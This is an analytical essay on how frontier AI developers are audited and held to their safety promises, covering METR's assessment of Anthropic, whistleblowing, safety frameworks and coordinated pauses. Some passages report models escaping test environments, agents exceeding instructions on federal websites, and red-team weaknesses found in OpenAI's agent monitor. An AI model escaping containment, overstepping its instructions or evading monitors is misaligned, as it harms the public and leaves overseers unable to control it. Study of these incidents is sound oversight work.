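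A governance audit might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. Mira Murati has described in court a model whose safety review was skipped. An internal auditor could have asked the company's lawyers whether they had really cleared that model, and reported their answer to the directors.

Companies can staff the audit department themselves, hire an outside firm to run it, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can review confidential material without sending it outside the company, but they may end up auditing controls they helped build. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share more sensitive material with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit on staff who brings in outside specialists.

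Timing audits is harder for AI developers than for companies in most industries. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit could therefore miss three generations of models. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing models and fast-changing systems more often, and governance yearly.

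Internal audit can be no more independent than the board that receives its reports. At Meta, the findings would go to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have chosen a majority of the directors who receive them. The public would not normally see the findings at either company, because internal audit reports are confidential.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

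The most thorough published outside check of a frontier developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In 2026 it examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, the people responsible for checking them will have less time to check each one.

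METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models for this assessment.

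Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a person or program can grade clearly. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised the team.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR's statistical range for that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

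METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life."

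Anthropic's staff had given a much larger number in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They may have been right about their own tasks, but an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for a training run, and it may produce nothing useful. Insiders who are sincere and hide nothing can still give a misleading impression, so outsiders need to check even an honest company's claims.

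METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true of that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

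In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But they thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote the evaluators' judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration." Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

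The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is weak evidence that METR will publish bad news, because a company about to sell shares may have welcomed it. The criticism of the August report is better evidence, and so is METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk.

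### The evidence readers cannot see

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the company down. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe and said readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

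Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. This reason has some merit, because a report meant to warn the public about dangerously fast progress should not speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and the company alone decided what to remove. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

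An official could examine the evidence privately, which would avoid most of the danger of publishing it. On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic to request an unredacted copy of the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy did not prevent Anthropic from sharing the report confidentially, and asked for a copy by December 11.

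Members of Parliament may be bad at keeping technical secrets, and they have no obvious way to judge an estimate of algorithmic progress without expert help. These are reasons to find a suitable official body, but they do not justify the company deciding by itself that no public authority may look.

### Access by invitation

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not own stock in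 the company they evaluate.

Through such access, the public has already learned things that Anthropic's own reports did not disclose. But Anthropic can still decide where evaluators look. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. A month before the October announcement, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. These decisions don't show whether Anthropic had something to hide.

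An evaluator that works by invitation also has to consider whether it will be invited back. METR acknowledged that it could lose access because of its willingness to criticize redactions. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the design of a pilot study, for example by leading it to offer participants a "silent exit option." Readers of such a study cannot know whether a company left because it disliked the findings.

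*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. It had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

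These ties are a weakness, but METR has criticized two Anthropic risk reports, which is strong evidence that it does not simply protect people it has ties to. Its lack of authority matters more. If a client refuses to show a financial auditor its books, the auditor can decline to approve the accounts, and a listed company needs that approval. Anthropic can release a model without METR's approval.

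| | Gujarat's auditors after the change | Auditor of a listed American company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks it? | A lottery | The board's audit committee | Anthropic invites it |
| Who pays it? | A central pool | The company | Donors |
| What may it see? | The plant's emissions | Whatever it needs to approve the accounts | What Anthropic agrees to show |
| What may it report? | All its readings, to the regulator | Its opinion of the accounts, to the public | Its conclusions, but only the evidence Anthropic allows |
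| Who checks it? | A second team that repeats its measurements | A national inspection board | Readers, as far as the redactions permit |

METR has a better payment arrangement than a financial auditor but does worse on almost everything else. An evaluator funded by donors doesn't have to fear losing a fee, but it may still fear losing access. Voluntary evaluation therefore works best when the company wants an honest assessment.

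### Audits from 2028

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. California's legislators considered including audits in SB 53 but dropped them before passing the bill.

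A yearly audit requirement prevents a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects good results. It should also produce a series of reports, so that readers can see whether a company has fixed the problems the last auditor found. But compulsory audits can be worthless. The law in Gujarat required factories to hire auditors, and those auditors missed most of the plants with illegal particulate emissions. Illinois could get the same result if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors and nobody repeats a sample of the work. To reduce that risk, a state official could, for instance, assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer.

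An auditor can most easily check whether a company did what its safety framework promised. The auditor can confirm that the company ran a test on time, or that a named executive approved a release, without deciding how dangerous the model is. But the company writes the framework, so a developer that makes vague promises will pass the audit easily.

### Who exposes fraud

Employees can observe a company all year, while auditors only visit. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Among the cases that companies had not revealed themselves, employees exposed 17 percent. The press and regulators from outside the financial markets each exposed 13 percent. Auditors exposed 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator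 of American financial markets, exposed 7 percent.

No one group caught most of the frauds, so a system that relies on a single kind of checker will miss many of them. The figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered and those that managers didn't attempt because they expected auditors to catch them. The figures are therefore a poor measure of the total value of auditing.

In 82 percent of the cases where an employee exposed fraud and their name became known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, and such fraud is common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the study but only 14 percent of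 those in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap.

An employee who reports that an AI model is dangerous gets no comparable reward if no one has been defrauded. Employees who own stock may lose money if the report lowers its price. For several years, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Vox revealed the practice in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

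Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision and had never used it to take anyone's stock. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company that power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people who kept quiet to protect their stock gave the company no reason to take it.

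In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing employees for criticism about risk and to let them raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed, but accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

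California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The dangerous activities do not have to be illegal. The employee can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors about reports every quarter. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

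The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem by accident may have to rely on weaker general laws. The act also does not mention journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely speak to.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That last gap matters because an evaluator gets much of its information from a company's staff. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

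OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. Developers need such policies, and people who work on safety can mishandle secrets too. The company may also be unable to describe the information publicly without repeating the harm.

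The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who help an outside evaluator have to share information that the company would not publish, and may find it hard to know how much they are allowed to share.

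The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a written rule that OpenAI rarely enforced, or the rule could have been clear and the breach serious. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their managers had authorized and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public. An investigator whom neither side had chosen could examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion.

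Whatever the truth, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Companies could limit the damage by agreeing in writing beforehand which subjects staff may discuss with an evaluator, and by letting employees talk to the evaluator without a manager's permission.

### Where financial audit stops being a model

Financial auditors work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, so two auditors examining the same accounts should usually agree on whether a company has recorded a sale too early. There are no settled standards for assessing AI risk. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions used, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. An auditor under pressure from a client could choose a convenient assumption without breaking any professional rule.

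Qualified auditors are also scarce. METR lists 25 technical staff, while a handful of developers employ thousands of people and can pay far more. The people best able to find flaws in a developer's tests may have recently worked there or hope to work there soon. Strict rules about such ties would make auditors more independent but exclude many people who understand the subject. Governments could pay to train more auditors, though that would take years.

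The hardest problem is that auditors of catastrophic risk have almost no record of past disasters to check their estimates against. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe that way. A developer could release a hundred models, each with that chance of disaster, and still have about a 61 percent chance of seeing none. Ruling out a risk that high with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 600 releases without a disaster, or about 180 years at one release every 110 days.

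Auditors can still check some of what a safe outcome depends on. A second team could repeat a random sample of a developer's tests, much as one did in Gujarat. Auditors could also stage a failure and see whether the safeguards catch it. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Repeating the exercise would test the fixes, but only against ways of evading the monitor that the testers had thought of.

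## Promises companies make about their own conduct

An auditor can discover that a safeguard does not work, but only the developer can repair it or hold back the model. Many developers have promised in their safety frameworks to do one or the other under certain conditions, usually before they know how much keeping those promises will cost.

### The parts of a safety framework

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent until it has filters that block such requests. The promise needs a threshold for how much help is too much, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a required response, which in this case is the filters. It also needs someone to decide whether the company has done enough. Finally, it needs a procedure for making changes, because the promise would do little to constrain a company that could rewrite it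 whenever it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a rule of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. The table is based on the version that took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Part | Anthropic's rule for AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| Test | None fixed in advance; the company weighs the evidence |
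| Response | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, checks on how models behave, and published risk reports |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy |
| Who can change the rule | The board, on a proposal from those two people and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That fairly describes the science, but it means the company's own leaders must judge whether the rule applies to them.

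Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change a promise without warning. It lists four versions that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Frequent revision makes sense in a fast-moving field, but it can also loosen a rule just as the rule begins to matter. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it activated the safeguards for such models the same month. It said the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from an employee stealing the weights. This is plausible, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same view if it had already met the stricter standard.

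The policy also gives the Trust's members a veto they otherwise lack. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report. The board could remove this veto by amending the policy, since it only has to consult the trustees about amendments.

### What twelve developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

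| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks were weakest in the areas that a promise to stop depends on. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate." The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision. On the danger of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

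Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods of measuring AI risk are still new. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

All the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that supplied the standard. Another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. The study scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a thorough document would score higher than a careful one with a short document. It is still good evidence about the promises. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often made it hard to determine what a company had promised, which anyone checking whether it kept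 its word would need to know.

The law may be making companies' promises vaguer. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives a written promise some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will," because nobody can prove that a company failed to consider something.

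### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

In 2023 leading AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the compliance of the sixteen companies that eventually signed, using only public evidence. The average score was slightly over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

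A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance. Some secrecy about security is reasonable. But unless an outsider confirms that the protection exists, the public cannot tell a company that kept its promise from one that forgot it, and neither company will gain or lose much by its choice.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a few others joined later. This pledge was easier to check. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so at least four companies had broken their promise. The signatories had also promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The low scores for defining acceptable risk suggest that even the companies that published a framework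 mostly kept only the easier commitment to produce a document, and not the commitment that might require them to stop developing or deploying a model.

### Why a lone promise is hard to keep

Competition helps explain this pattern. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to delay a powerful model for more safety work. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

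| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather delay together than release together. But whatever B does, A gains a point by releasing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B delays, and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both delaying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

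If A promises to delay whatever B does, B still does better by releasing, and A gets 1 point. B may not believe the promise, because A would gain a point by breaking it. The promise would be credible only if breaking it also led to a loss of more than one point for A, for example through a large fine or the resignation of its best researchers.

A conditional promise changes B's choice. If A promises to match B's choice, B can no longer get 4 by releasing while A delays. B gets 3 by delaying and 2 by releasing, so it delays. A also gets 3 and does not risk being left with 1. For this to work, A has to see what B is doing and respond before B has gained much from an early release. B must also trust A to keep its promise, because once B has delayed, A could get 4 by releasing.

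Repeated dealings can create some of that trust. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and if either one cheats, both stop delaying for good. A developer that cheats gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If a developer gives each round a weight of δ relative to the one before, as in the example of the king's debts, continued delay is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Delay is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. If the other developer takes an extra round to notice the cheating, δ must be at least 0.71. Outside evaluators can therefore make restraint easier even if they can't punish anyone, because detecting cheating sooner shortens the time in which a developer gains from it.

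Some developers may place little weight on future payoffs (a low δ). A company that expects the next generation of models to decide the race, because those models will build their own successors, has little use for a good reputation afterwards.

The payoffs could also misstate what developers want. If A's leaders feared a disaster enough to value releasing alone at only 2.5, they would rather match B's delay than exploit it. They would still release if B did, so they would need to be confident that B would wait, but they would not need the threat of a fine to keep their promise. Many people at these companies may feel this way. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a statement about slowing development together, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, and the chief scientists of both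 companies. Signing required little sacrifice, so it is modest evidence of what they would do when a delay required a large one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was a unilateral promise. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

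The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy replaced this with conditional promises. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

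Anthropic will wait if no rival is close enough to exploit the delay, or if every rival that close is being careful. It does not promise to wait if even one of them is careless, and one careless rival also releases it from its promise to match the others. If four rivals are each independently 80 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is 41 percent. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its evidence about its rivals is strong.

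The policy gives the same reason as the payoff table. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. The post cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible."

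Anthropic argued that the old policy had still pushed it to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. One company's promise can apparently improve its conduct, and even lead others to make similar promises, as long as the promise is not too hard to keep.

Critics took the change as proof that companies abandon such promises when they become too burdensome to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. The organizers of a public statement against Anthropic cited the change again in November.

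Anthropic could have foreseen most of its reasons for withdrawing the promise, as critics say. It says it recognized in 2023 that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, yet it promised to pause anyway. Anthropic also concedes in the February policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen," so it withdrew the promise before facing that situation. The withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for careless rivals.

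In Anthropic's defense, it could have kept the promise to pause and quietly weakened it. The old policy left its highest safety levels mostly undefined, so the company could have defined them loosely enough that it would never have to pause. By changing the policy openly, Anthropic at least told governments not to rely on it to pause alone. But the change also shows how little the original promise bound the company, since the board could remove it and nobody outside had the power to block that decision.

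### After the threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from its current models.

Under the February text, Anthropic must do more safety work and accept more scrutiny if a model crosses this threshold. If the public version of a risk report on such a model leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. This could give readers an independent opinion on redactions like those in METR's assessment, although Anthropic would choose the reviewer.

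Reaching the threshold does not by itself require a pause, and neither promise to delay clearly applies. Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that one measure of OpenAI's progress had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Anthropic also could not easily show that all its rivals have the danger under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes a structured safety document before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats a full argument that the risk is acceptable as an "aspirational north star."

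The original policy would have required Anthropic to stop if the required safeguards were not ready. Under the new one, the company is expected to work on safeguards and report its progress while it continues. It listed its shares nine days after the announcement. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to help build better AI. A company that tells investors this has a strong motive to conclude that the conditions for a delay have not been met.

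### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has stopped work several times without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 18, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. The company was also rewriting its safety framework.

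OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and testing of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

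During that pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against the risk of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers, which left it with one fewer product to show there.

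These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes give something up for safety. In the payoff table, OpenAI accepted the position of the developer that delays while its rival goes ahead, but only briefly. The September pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the typical time between major models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. California's attorney general was already investigating the Hugging Face incident, and another escape would have strengthened his case. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September to preserve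 capacity for existing ones. A break in training may have freed some chips to serve customers. Nothing shows that this was the motive, but it could mean that OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it appeared to.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI's leaders would make large sacrifices to put safety first. If leaders of that kind would pause after such incidents 90 percent of the time, and other leaders would do so 60 percent of the time because of the bad publicity, a pause should raise her estimate to 60 percent. A long pause that nobody had demanded, and that a rival used to overtake OpenAI, would be much stronger evidence.

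Even that would show only what the leaders were willing to do at the time, and would not bind them or their successors to do the same next year. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training.

Some of the changes OpenAI made have outlasted the pause. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes rules OpenAI published on November 18. Models are now trained without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. These rules are specific enough for an evaluator to test, which makes them more useful than most of what Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks, but OpenAI is still free to change them.

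### Attempts at a shared limit

OpenAI's leaders have argued that they should not have to do this alone. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause in coordination with rival developers. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that careful developers needed shared rules to avoid falling behind.

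The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

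Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier and published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and colleagues calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current figure would take about four months to reach at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

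A limit of this kind would be much harder to reinterpret than a promise to avoid "severe" risk, but it would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that developers could easily game a limit on loss. He said they would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better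 training methods.

Two days earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which includes an example of how to game the limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would catch this trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would store up better methods while they waited, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. In the payoff table, this would raise the reward for cheating above 4.

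They nevertheless support the proposal, because it would gain time and set a standard that developers could improve later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what an improved standard might include: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. An agreement using several such measures would be harder to evade than a limit on loss alone, though it would require more inspection.

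None of this is yet a conditional promise. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, developers could adopt the common limits individually. If each did so regardless of what the others did, each promise would be as hard to keep as the one Anthropic gave up. To change a rival's incentives, a company would have to announce which limit it would observe, who else had to observe it, and what it would do if they stopped. Constantin notes that the November 30 proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or the penalty for breaking it.

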